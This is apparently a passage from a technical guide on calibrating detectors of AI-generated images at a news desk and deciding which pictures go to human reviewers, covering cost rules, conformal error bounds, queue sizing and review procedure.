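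Now suppose the detectors share many of their errors, so that both flag 70% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine images. The true likelihood ratio for a double flag is then 0.70 ÷ 0.02 = 35, and the probability that a double-flagged image is fake is only 42%. Both detectors would flag 196 genuine images a day, compared with about 25 if their errors were independent. They would also both miss 20 fakes a day, rather than the eight the desk would expect from independent detectors.

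Shared errors are likely in practice, since most of the detectors in WildAIGC-Bench missed many of the same fakes. A safer method is to run all the checks on the same labelled images and count how often each combination of results occurs among fakes and among genuine pictures. With many checks there are too many combinations to count, but a statistical model fitted to all the results together can account for two detectors that largely repeat each other.

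Disagreement between checks is also informative. Farooq, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning*, built a face-forgery detector that uses three streams of evidence: overall appearance, consistency between facial features, and the relations among facial and low-level image features. They trained it to output higher uncertainty when the streams conflict. On Celeb-DF-v2, a video collection not used in training, its ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the best of five rival detectors and 0.089 for a version with only the appearance stream. The streams were trained together in one network, so it is unclear whether combining separate checks, such as a watermark reader and an image search, would bring the same benefit.

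### Adults and multimodal models on the same portraits

Both general multimodal models and people can give a confidence with their answers. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same pictures. These were real portraits from a public collection and imitations of each, made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. After four practice portraits, 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits, half of them real. Nineteen models were given four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits one at a time, giving an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason for each.

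Kim and colleagues measure judges' ability to distinguish the two kinds of portrait separately from their tendency to favour one answer. The first measure, sensitivity (d′), is z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a judge who guesses. The second, response bias (c), is −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]. It is 0 for a judge who favours neither answer and negative for one who favours "AI".

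| | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| 30s | 87.7% | 2.27 | about 0 |
| 40s | 80.5% | 1.76 | about 0 |
| 50s | 71.8% | 1.24 | about 0 |
| 60s | 65.9% | 0.87 | about 0 |
| gpt-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| claude-fable-5 (Anthropic) | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |

Older adults were worse at telling the portraits apart, but they didn't lean more towards either answer. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 roughly matched adults in their 20s and 30s. Two of the five models released the following month did better, averaging about 92% over five other sets of practice examples. The weakest model, Meta's llama-4-maverick, scored 58.3% because it labeled nearly everything as real. Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8 had the opposite bias and labeled only 31.8% of the real photographs as real.

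Response bias matters more at a news desk, where most pictures are genuine, than in this test, where half the portraits were real. Claude-fable-5 caught every AI portrait but also flagged 22.7% of the photographs. At those rates, the desk would catch all 200 daily fakes but wrongly flag about 2,230 genuine pictures, so 8% of flags would be right. Gpt-5.6-sol missed about 13% of the AI portraits but flagged only one of the 66 photographs. At the desk, about 54% of its flags would be right, although its false-alarm rate is based on a single error and could easily be several times too low.

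Kim and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the human balance between the two answers, which is separate from the calibration of stated probabilities. The newer models improved on the latter. Most of the June models were overconfident. Llama-4-maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5%, 29 points above its accuracy, while the gap for gpt-5.6-sol was 0.1 points. Most June models were also about as confident when wrong as when right, while gpt-5.6-sol was 8.5 points more confident when right and claude-fable-5 was 9.3 points more confident. Their Brier scores of 0.073 and 0.070 were better than the best June score of 0.098.

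Among the adults, more confident people tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.379. This correlation compares different people and doesn't show whether each person was more confident about the portraits they got right, so we can't use it to tell whether confidence is a better guide to accuracy for people or for models.

The models' answers were also unstable. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different practice examples, and on average 25.7% of a model's answers changed at least once. Part of this was run-to-run noise, since between 1.5% and 11.6% of answers changed when they repeated an identical request for four of the June models. Changing the examples had about four times the effect of the noise for the two steadier models, but barely more effect than the noise for the two OpenAI models. Even gpt-5.6-sol fell to 84.5% with one set of examples. A calibrator therefore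 applies only to the exact prompt, examples and model version that produced its data.

The models' written reasons don't solve the problem. When a model called an AI portrait too smooth, its accuracy was 24.4 percentage points higher than usual, but when it said the same about a real photograph, its accuracy was 77.6 points lower than usual. The phrase mostly reflected the model's answer rather than whether the image was real. Nearly half of the adults cited feeling or intuition as a basis for their answers, but no model did.

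The adults were volunteers, recruited largely through social media, and the test used only clean portraits from two generators. The pictures had also been online since August 2025 in a form that revealed which were real, so some models may have trained on them. The leading models' accuracy on this test is probably a poor predictor of their accuracy on screenshots of news events.

### When uncertainty estimates help

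Some detectors report an uncertainty estimate alongside their score. Gardoș tested a common way of producing one, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same picture through the network 20 times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. The average output is the predicted probability, and the spread is the uncertainty. Another popular measure, the entropy of the average output, adds no information because it depends only on that probability. It is highest at 50% and falls as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

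Gardoș tested whether the spread adds information by comparing pictures with similar predicted probabilities. Between 55% and 75%, the error rates of high-spread and low-spread pictures differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, with confidence intervals that included zero. Between 85% and 95%, the error rate of the higher-spread half was 3.0 points higher for one network and 2.5 for the other. When only the top and bottom fifths by spread were compared, the gaps were 4.0 and 3.3 points. This suggests that the spread helps only when the predicted probability is already high.

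Even that is doubtful. By a rough calculation, an interval as narrow as the one reported for the 3.0-point gap would require nearly 900 pictures in that probability band alone, but the whole test set had 600. The text and the table are also inconsistent about which differences are significant.

For pictures from unfamiliar generators, Gardoș reports overall calibration but not the comparison within probability bands. The stronger network's ECE was 0.108. Averaging 20 runs lowered it to 0.062, and averaging five separately trained networks lowered it to 0.058. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.055 with a single run. The weaker network's ECE fell from 0.145 to about 0.08 with all three methods. If these figures hold up, a desk that only wants better calibration gains little from the extra computing that averaging requires.

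### Unfamiliar generators

Temperature scaling may have worked on new generators in that test because the networks could still rank most of those fakes above photographs. Biswas found much worse results where detectors lose that ability. Biswas fitted a calibrator to pictures from six face-forgery generators that the detector handled well, then applied it unchanged to 15 others. The ECE was 0.097 on the generator whose fakes the detector ranked best and 0.514 on PixArt, where the ranking was slightly worse than chance. A generator's release date had no significant effect once Biswas accounted for the detector's ranking ability.

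Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new generator corrected the probabilities. About 100 video frames were usually enough to bring the ECE down to 0.03–0.05, and on PixArt a calibrator fitted to a larger labelled set achieved 0.024. But recalibrating can't make the detector better at recognising PixArt images. It mostly gives every image a probability close to the share of fakes in the calibration set, so the probabilities are well calibrated but don't help separate fakes from real images.

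A detector's scores may reveal poor calibration before anyone has labels. Biswas found that, for one detector, the average entropy of a batch of scores identified the generators on which it was poorly calibrated almost perfectly, but the signal was much weaker for a second detector. Low uncertainty can also accompany poor accuracy. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, trained a detector on four face-manipulation methods at a time and tested it on a fifth. It got only 18% right on FaceSwap, yet its uncertainty was lower there (0.193) than on NeuralTextures (0.252), where it got 71% right.

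A news desk's pictures don't arrive sorted by generator. A new generator's fakes might make up less than one percent of the intake, so their effect on the average entropy would probably be too small to notice.

### A recalibration procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a complete recalibration routine at a news desk, so the following is design advice based on the results above.

The labelled images should come from the desk's own intake, compressed or cropped as they were when they arrived. The labels need evidence other than the detector's score, such as a located original or a creator's admission. Some images must come from a random sample that includes cleared pictures, because a desk that labels only flagged images learns nothing about the fakes it misses. All copies of one picture, and ideally all pictures of one event, should be kept together in either the fitting set or the test set.

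A random sample of 100 images would contain only about two fakes, so the desk can instead collect at least 100 confirmed fakes and 100 genuine images. It can then fit a simple curve, such as Platt scaling, and correct for the base rate. It needs a second set of similar size for testing. Biswas switched to isotonic regression only with 1,000 or more calibration images, which seems a reasonable rule.

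The desk needs many more genuine images to support a high probability. If 2% of images are fake, a flag must have a likelihood ratio of 441 for a flagged image to be 90% likely to be fake. A detector that catches 80% of fakes could then wrongly flag only about 0.18% of genuine images, or fewer than one in 500. A hundred genuine images are too few to establish a rate that low, so the desk would need several thousand.

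There is little evidence on how often to recalibrate. The weak effect of release dates suggests that it is better to respond to changes in the pictures or the software than to follow a fixed schedule. The desk should test calibration after any update to the detector, model or prompt, and whenever a platform changes its compression. A monthly test on newly labelled pictures would be a sensible backstop. The base rate can change overnight during a riot or an election, but the desk can adjust for this with just a new random sample and the odds formula.

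When a new generator appears, the desk should stop relying on low scores for pictures that might come from it, and give more weight to provenance data, watermarks and searches for earlier copies. It can then collect about 100 of the generator's images and check whether the detector scores them higher than genuine photographs. If it does, the desk adds the images to the calibration set in proportion to their estimated share of current fakes. The desk uses one calibrator for all generators because it usually can't tell which generator made an incoming picture. If the scores separate the new images from genuine photographs little better than chance, recalibration won't help, and the desk needs a detector that can recognise the new images.

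## Deciding which images go to a person

A 5% chance that a picture is fake may be acceptable in a gallery of readers' sunsets but not on the front page. To decide whether a person should review a picture, the desk therefore has to know how likely it is to be fake and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The software can clear a picture, reject it or send it for review. Rejecting a picture means only that the desk doesn't use it, and publicly calling it a fake would be a much more serious step.

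### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a picture is fake, M the cost of missing a fake, R the cost of rejecting a genuine picture, and k the cost of a review. Clearing the picture costs p × M on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a review costs just k. The software should choose the option with the lowest average cost.

Review has a lower expected loss than clearing if p is above k ÷ M, and a lower expected loss than rejecting if p is below 1 − k ÷ R. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for a review, 100 for a missed fake and 5 for a wrongly rejected photograph. The software then clears pictures with p below 1%, rejects those above 80%, and sends the rest to a person. The desk doesn't need exact values for the three losses, because only their ratios matter.

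Researchers call this a reject option, because the software can leave a case undecided. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. In the simplest version, either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1 and handing over a case carries a loss of c, so a person gets every case where p is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability matters only near the edges of this band. If c is 0.2, the software makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. For a news desk, where most pictures are genuine, calibration matters most when p is low, around 1%.

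Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of fakes and rejects a share f of genuine pictures, the expected cost of a review is:

k + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × R

Setting this equal to the cost of clearing gives the lower edge of the band, and setting it equal to the cost of rejecting gives the upper edge:

lower edge = (k + fR) ÷ [(1 − m)M + fR]

upper edge = [(1 − f)R − k] ÷ [(1 − f)R + mM]

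| Reviewer | Cost of rejecting a genuine picture (R) | Pictures to review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 5 | 1% to 80% |
| Misses 10% of fakes, rejects 5% of genuine pictures | 5 | 1.4% to 25% |
| Misses 10% of fakes, rejects 5% of genuine pictures | 100 | 6% to 90% |

Using the fallible reviewer barely changes the lower edge but greatly lowers the upper edge. Each fake sent to this reviewer causes an average loss of 10 units, because one in ten gets through and each of those causes a loss of 100. Dropping a genuine picture causes a loss of only 5. Once a picture has a 25% chance of being fake, dropping it has a lower expected loss than sending it to the reviewer.

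If rejecting a genuine picture also costs 100 units, the software should hardly ever reject one by itself, so the upper edge rises to 90%. The lower edge rises too, because the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of genuine pictures, which now costs an average of 5 units per genuine picture reviewed. At a 3% chance of a fake, clearing the picture costs 3 units on average and reviewing it costs 6.15. Sending more pictures to a fallible reviewer can therefore do harm, even if reviewers' time is free.

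At the news desk, a flagged picture has a 24.6% chance of being fake and a cleared one about 0.4%. With R at 5, the flagged pictures only just fall inside the band for review. Reviewing all 650 leads to a loss of about 2,370 units a day, compared with 2,450 for rejecting them all and 16,000 for clearing them all. With R at 100, the loss is 4,700 for reviewing them and 49,000 for rejecting them. The case for review therefore depends heavily on how much the desk minds rejecting genuine pictures.

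### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of images that the software decides without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those images. The desk's software clears 9,350 of 10,000 images, including 40 fakes, so its coverage is 93.5% and its selective risk is 0.43%. If the desk sends more of the doubtful images to people, coverage falls, and selective risk should fall too.

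How much it falls depends on whether the score is lower for cases the software gets wrong. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, note that a calibrated probability of the chosen answer is the best possible score for this purpose. They also found that similarity scores from models that match images with text are poorly calibrated. Such a score can show which of two captions fits a picture better, but the same value can mean different things for different pictures, so a fixed threshold works badly.

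*Sem-Detect* (2026) gives an example from text, using a classifier that labels academic peer reviews as human-written, AI-generated or AI-refined. The classifier's average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With reviews below 0.80 sent to a person, it classified the other 79% automatically, with 94.7% accuracy. About 4% of all the reviews would therefore be misclassified without a person seeing them.

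Selective risk, the error rate among cleared images, is also easy to confuse with the error rate over all incoming images. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines the two separately. If software cleared 1,000 of the desk's 10,000 images and 30 of those 1,000 were fake, errors would make up 3% of the cleared images but 0.3% of the intake. An editor about to use a cleared picture needs the 3% figure, though a desk that has to keep total harm under a fixed limit might care more about the 0.3%.

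### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error bound

A desk can use labelled images to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit. Suppose it fixes a threshold, takes a random sample of 300 images that fall below it, and finds no fakes. If 1% of such images were fake, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The desk can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

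If one of the 300 is fake, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. In general, the limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which follows from the binomial distribution.

Trying several thresholds on the same images and keeping the best one spoils the calculation, because one of them may pass by luck. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use a standard correction, which the desk could apply as follows:

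1. Fix the limit, the confidence level and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. Divide the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee among the candidates. Ten thresholds get 0.5% each.
3. For each threshold, count the labelled images that the software would clear and the fakes among them, and work out the upper limit.
4. Use the threshold that clears the most images while keeping the upper limit below the target. If none does, the software clears nothing.

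With ten candidate thresholds, the number of error-free images needed to show an error rate below 1% rises from 300 to about 530. The desk could instead choose a threshold using one set of images and test only that threshold on another.

Guarantees can greatly reduce coverage. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested software that checks claims about what a picture shows, such as whether it contains a particular object. Half the claims were false. Even without the statistical correction, the software had to abstain on 82% of all claims to keep errors among the accepted ones to 5%. A desk where only 2% of images are fake has an easier task, but probably also a stricter limit on errors.

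They had the software zoom in on parts of the picture when the first score was borderline. With a guaranteed error limit of 10%, this raised the share of claims the software could accept from 23% to 32%. Zooming in for every claim was worse than never zooming in, because it also raised the scores of false claims. Keeping the old threshold after zooming in pushed errors over the limit in almost every trial. A desk that adds an automatic image search for borderline pictures would likewise have to recalibrate its threshold on the results after the search.

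#### Conformal selection

Conformal selection replaces the binomial calculation with a simple count. In Bai and Jin's version, the software takes a set of n labelled images and counts the fakes that scored no higher than the new picture. It clears the new picture if

(1 + number of such fakes) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted error rate. With 1,999 labelled images and a limit of 0.5%, the software clears a picture only if at most nine fakes scored as low. On average, no more than 0.5% of all arriving images will then be both fake and cleared. That allows up to 50 missed fakes a day.

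This limit holds however bad the detector is, but it doesn't cap the share of fakes among the cleared images. A detector that scored images at random could clear about a quarter of them and still meet the limit, since a quarter of the 2% that are fake is 0.5%. But 2% of the cleared images would be fake, the same as before the check. A desk that wants to rely on its cleared images needs Bai and Jin's separate procedure, which considers a whole batch of images and limits the expected error rate among the cleared ones.

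The binomial bound gives a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the chosen threshold is safe, whereas the limit from the conformal count holds on average over many possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set might therefore still give a conformal threshold that is too generous.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods assume that the new images are like the labelled ones. Conformal selection requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new images together is equally likely. The binomial bound requires the stronger condition that images are independent draws from the same source, so 20 copies of one viral fake don't count as 20 independent images.

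A new generator, a riot, or a forger who tests pictures against the detector can suddenly break these conditions. Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of images changes but the chance that an image of a given kind is fake stays the same. A new generator changes that chance too, so the extension wouldn't cover it.

Earlier steps in the pipeline can cause the same problem. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) show in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selecting cases before calibration can make the remaining cases different from the labelled ones. If the desk first sends all war photographs to people, it should use the same rule to remove them from the calibration set.

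The guarantee is also an average over all cleared images. A selective risk of 1% could mean that almost none of the cleared sports pictures are fake but 20% of the cleared pictures of an attack are.

### Counting the reviewer as part of the system

The cost rule so far uses the same miss rate and false rejection rate for every picture. In learning to defer, the software estimates how likely it is to be wrong about each picture and how likely the available reviewer is to be wrong, and hands the picture over only if that lowers the expected cost.

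If a picture has a 30% chance of being fake, M is 100 and R is 5, rejecting it has an expected loss of 3.5 units. Sending it to the ordinary reviewer has an expected loss of about 4.2, so the software should reject it. A specialist who misses only 2% of fakes would reduce the expected loss from review to about 1.8, and the software should then send the picture to her. For clean AI portraits, sending the picture to a person might be a mistake, because the best model in Kim and colleagues' test did better on them than any age group of adults.

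To learn these differences, the software needs past pictures that have both a reliable label and the reviewer's own answer. A small desk will have few such pictures for each reviewer and subject, so the software can probably learn the differences only for broad groups of subjects, such as local scenes or portraits.

Some kinds of image benefit more from human review than others, and a system can take this into account without estimates for each reviewer. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise the common practice of reviewing every post whose score falls between two fixed thresholds. Two kinds of post can have the same average harm, but the harm may vary much more within one kind than within the other. Reviewers add more value on the more varied kind, because the software's average is often wrong about an individual post. Their model assumes that reviewers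 always find the true answer, which makes human review look better than it is.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the software and the reviewers as one system. Their framework, READY, comes from the AI company Scale AI. It calculates the share of cases that the whole system gets right:

reliability = coverage × software's success rate on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate on the cases they receive

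The reviewers' success rate must be measured on the cases they receive, because those are likely to be harder than average. READY then looks for the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target, freezes it and tests it on new cases. The threshold passes only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability meets the target.

In a test on 750 questions about patients' medical records, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly without help and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at identifying its mistakes. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached 76.2% on the test cases, but it failed because its lower confidence limit was 72.5%, below the target.

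Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases, aiming five points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds then met their targets on the other half, compared with only 46% without the margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

No clinicians reviewed the cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which capped every system's reliability at 90%. They report that Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. A desk that hasn't measured its own reviewers' accuracy could publish the same kind of break-even figure.

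READY's formula gives the news desk with the fallible reviewer a reliability of 99.2%. That figure overstates how well the desk catches fakes, because 98% of its pictures are genuine. The detector flags 160 of the 200 daily fakes and the reviewer stops 144 of those, so the desk stops 72% of fakes. READY also allows a separate limit on severe failures, which would be more useful here than overall reliability.

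### When a confident score isn't enough

A rule based only on the detector's probability can't send a person the images that the detector gets confidently wrong. The detector rated all 40 of the desk's missed fakes as safe. Sending some of them to a person requires triggers that don't depend on that probability alone.

#### Disagreement between checks

Conflicts between different kinds of evidence are probably the most useful. An image might carry a valid camera signature even though a search finds a copy older than the signature. Or a detector might give a low score to an image with an AI watermark. In either case, a person should find out which piece of evidence is misleading.

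Disagreement between two detectors is weaker evidence, but it can still justify a review. In the calibration example, the two overlapping detectors each flag 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine images. The second flags 314 images a day that the first clears, and 20 of them (6.4%) are fake. That share is well above the 1.4% at which review becomes worthwhile if R is 5, but reviewing all 314 would increase the reviewers' work by almost half.

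Real pairs of detectors often help less. In Yu and colleagues' test, adding a visual detector to a general multimodal model improved balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 pairs. Detectors also share weaknesses, and a rule that sends an image to a person only when detectors disagree misses any fake that they all accept.

#### Unfamiliar input

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. An ambiguous picture resembles both fakes and genuine photographs, so it usually gets a middling score. A novel picture is unlike anything in the training data and can get any score, including a very confident one.

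Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, trained a detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion and tested it on five other generators. The detector's own probability predicted its mistakes less well on the new generators. They combined several other signals, including how far a picture was from the training images and how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off. The combined measure held back about 70% of the wrong answers on the new generators, along with some correct ones. When they altered images to fool the detector, it held back about 61% of the successful attacks.

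These are useful results, but about three in ten mistakes on new generators still got through. The generators in the test, such as BigGAN and GLIDE, are also several years old, so the figures may not carry over to current ones. A desk can add its own cruder warnings for cases such as an unknown file format or a type of scene missing from the calibration images.

#### A random sample

Every other trigger depends on somebody anticipating the problem. Reviewing a random sample of the images that the software would decide alone can reveal errors that nobody expected. If the desk reviews 1% of its 9,350 cleared images, people see about 94 extra images a day and find a fake roughly every two and a half days.

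Reviewing a random sample of the images the software cleared is a poor way to catch fakes, but the desk can use the results in an audit to estimate how many fakes the software misses. The review also provides labels for cleared images, which the desk needs for recalibration. Lykouris and Weng call the lack of such labels selective sampling, and they reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions. A random sample is less efficient for training than posts chosen this way, but it gives a fairer picture of the errors.

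### Stakes

In principle, the cost rule already accounts for consequences. If missing a fake on the front page costs 10,000 units, a perfect reviewer should see every picture with more than a 0.01% chance of being fake. But showing that fewer than 0.01% of a group of pictures are fake would take about 30,000 labelled images, none of them fake. Few desks could collect that many, so it is simpler to send every front-page picture to a person.

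The probability also covers only whether a picture is fake, not whether its caption is false, as it was for the burning bus. A rule based on how a picture will be used can send it to someone who can check both. If the software clears a minor picture, nobody checks the caption unless something else flags a problem.

The following table is a starting point for such rules, not a tested standard:

| Use of the picture | Example | Main harm from a mistake | Route |
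|---|---|---|---|
| Minor illustration | A reader's sunset in a weather gallery | Slight embarrassment | Cost rule and random sample |
| Prominent news | A burning bus as the lead picture | Misleading many readers | Always one person |
| Accusation | A photograph said to show who carried out an attack | Blaming the wrong party | Always two people, one with knowledge of the subject |
| Label on a user's post | A platform marking a political picture as manipulated | Wrongly accusing the user | A person before the label appears |
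| Insurance claim | A photograph of a dented car | Paying for false damage, or refusing an honest customer | Software may approve small claims; a person decides every refusal |
| Proof of safety | A photograph filed to show that a fire hazard is gone | Leaving people in danger | A person compares it with earlier pictures and may order an inspection |

The last row is based on the edited storefront photograph in Yu and colleagues' collection. The Chinese newspaper *Dazhong News* reported the case. An inspector who relied on a low fake score would have left the hazard in place.

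A picture's use can change after the software has cleared it. If an editor moves a gallery picture to the front page, the desk should run the routing rule again.

### Fitting the queue to its staff

The 650 flags take 65 hours to review at six minutes each. A reviewer who works six hours a day at 85% load spends 5.1 of those hours on reviews, so the desk needs 13 reviewers. Adding the 314 pictures on which the detectors disagree and a 1% sample of the rest brings the total to 1,054 pictures a day, which would take 21 reviewers. That estimate leaves out the front-page pictures and any that need more than six minutes.

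The spare 15% isn't idle time that a manager can safely cut. Pictures arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a busy reviewer falls behind and has little chance to catch up. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, random arrivals at a steady average rate and widely varying review times. The average time from a picture's arrival to the end of its review is then:

average time = average review time ÷ (1 − load)

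| Load | Average time with six-minute reviews |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 85% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 60 minutes |
| 95% | 120 minutes |

Raising one reviewer's load from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work done but makes each picture take four times as long. Pictures wait far less when thirteen reviewers share one queue. If all thirteen work the same six hours and pictures arrive steadily, the average wait before someone picks up a picture is about a minute.

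News doesn't arrive steadily, though. Thirteen people can review 130 pictures an hour, and on an ordinary day about 108 arrive each working hour. If 200 arrive in one hour during a riot, 70 are left over, and the team needs more than three hours to clear them even if arrivals return to normal.

Fixed thresholds make such peaks worse because they keep sending pictures to a queue that is already full. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a post to reviewers only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause to other posts. The rule estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations it did much better than rules that ignored the queue, but they don't report a trial on a working platform. The need for such a rule is clear at large platforms. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts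 a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer.

The news desk could get a similar effect by raising k, the penalty for each review, as the queue grows. If k doubles from 1 to 2, the fallible reviewer's band with R at 5 shrinks from 1.4–25% to 2.5–19%. While k is raised, the desk accepts more errors from the software. It should do so openly and record the k used for each decision. The adjustment should not apply to pictures that always need a person.

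#### Which picture comes first

Sorting the queue by the expected loss that a review prevents per minute is better than sorting by the probability of a fake, which puts obvious fakes at the top even though reviewing them may change nothing. For each image, the software takes the expected loss from clearing or rejecting it without review, whichever is lower, subtracts the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes, and divides the result by the expected review time.

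Suppose a minor picture has a 5% chance of being fake. With M at 100 and R at 5, a six-minute review avoids about 4 units, or 0.67 a minute. A possible lead picture has a 3% chance of being fake, but its M is 1,000 and its R is 100. Reviewing it takes 20 minutes and avoids about 22 units, or 1.1 a minute, so it should come first even though it is less likely to be fake and takes longer.

A review that finishes after the front page has gone out is of little use, so the software should put pictures that can still make their deadline ahead of those that can't. Minor pictures might then wait forever, so the desk could also move pictures up the queue as they get older.

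#### When a deadline passes

Some images will reach their deadline before a reviewer is free, so the desk should decide in advance what happens to them. A newsroom can usually leave the image out. A platform might keep the post up without a label and recommend it to fewer people until someone has reviewed it. An insurer should extend the review and tell the customer, because an automatic refusal would punish honest customers for a staff shortage. The law may set some of these deadlines and limit the options.

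For minor images, the cost rule can set the default. Without a reviewer, clearing has a lower expected cost than rejecting if p is below R ÷ (M + R), which is 4.8% when M is 100 and R is 5.

Because a default is a decision made without a person, the desk should include these pictures in the software's coverage and selective risk, and mark them "not reviewed". Otherwise an overloaded desk could report that people handle all its difficult cases, even though many of them time out and receive the default.

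### The routing rule

In the pseudocode below, `CLEAR_LIMIT` is the threshold from the labelled-data test, and `queue_price` rises with the number of pictures waiting. The random sample comes after the software has made its choice, so the desk can compare that choice with the reviewer's.

```
function route(image):
    # Triggers that apply whatever the score
    if image.use requires a person:
        return REVIEW, reason = "consequence"
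    if the checks conflict:
        return REVIEW, reason = "disagreement"
    if the image is unlike the calibration images:
        return REVIEW, reason = "unfamiliar input"

    # Cost rule
    p = calibrated probability that the image is fake
    M, R = costs of a missed fake and a lost genuine image for image.use
    m, f = reviewer's miss rate and false rejection rate
    k = base_review_cost + queue_price

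    clear_cost  = p * M
    reject_cost = (1 - p) * R
    review_cost = k + p * m * M + (1 - p) * f * R

    choice = option with the lowest cost

    # Never clear above the tested threshold
    if choice == CLEAR and p > CLEAR_LIMIT:
        choice = REVIEW

    if choice == REVIEW:
        return REVIEW, reason = "cost or clearing limit"

    # Check a sample of the software's own decisions
    if random number between 0 and 1 < 0.01:
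        save choice where the reviewer cannot see it
        return REVIEW, reason = "random sample"

    return choice, reason = "software decision"

when a reviewer becomes free:
    take the image with the highest avoided cost per minute
    among those that can still meet their deadline
    if there are none, take the oldest image waiting

when image.use changes:
    run route(image) again

when a deadline passes without a review:
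    apply the default for image.use
    mark the image "not reviewed"
    count it as a software decision
```

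## How human review works and where it fails

The routing rule takes the reviewer's miss rate and false rejection rate as given. Both rates depend on how the desk organises the review, including what the reviewer sees first, whether a second person checks the picture, and how many of the pictures in the queue are fake.

### One review, step by step

The following procedure is design advice, although experiments on automation bias support parts of it. Suppose the picture of the burning bus reaches a reviewer.

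1. She sees the picture, its caption and its intended use. The screen hides the detector's score and the reason for routing, because a reason such as "disagreement" would give away part of the machine's answer.
2. She writes down how likely she thinks it is that the picture is fake and, separately, that the caption is false. The software saves both answers so that she can't change them later.
3. She opens the evidence from the file: any manifest, watermark or metadata.
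4. She looks for the source, place and time. She searches for earlier copies, asks the sender for the original file and other frames from the same moment, and compares shop signs and road markings with street-view images. For the bus, the search turns up the three-year-old post.
5. She tests an innocent explanation for each oddity. A strange edge around the bus might come from recompression.
6. The software now shows her the detector's score and any comments from a multimodal model. If she changes her mind, she records what changed it.
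7. She gives a verdict with her reasons, or escalates the picture.

Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, a guide based on a workflow from the forensic software company Amped Software, similarly recommends comparing several kinds of evidence, testing other explanations and recording each tool's settings. But it puts the AI detector first, so the examiner knows the detector's result before looking at anything else.

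The reviewer should escalate if strong pieces of evidence conflict, if the picture implicates somebody in wrongdoing, or if she lacks knowledge the question requires, such as how to identify a munition. "Unresolved" should also be an acceptable result, or reviewers will guess.

Hiding the score achieves little if the queue contains only flagged pictures, since reviewers then know what the detector concluded. The desk's queue also includes pictures on which two detectors disagree and a random sample of cleared ones, so the reviewer can't tell why any particular picture is there. About 180 of the queue's 1,054 pictures (17%) are fake.

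### Second readers and adjudication

A second reader repeats the review without seeing the first verdict. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of pictures on which they give the same answer, but that share is misleading when fakes are rare. Suppose two readers review the same 1,000 pictures and each calls 20 fake, but only 10 pictures are flagged by both. They agree on 98% of the whole set but on only a third of the 30 pictures that either called fake.

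Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each called 2% of pictures fake at random would agree 96.08% of the time (0.02² + 0.98²). If the observed agreement is 98%, kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa does not measure accuracy, because two reviewers who make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

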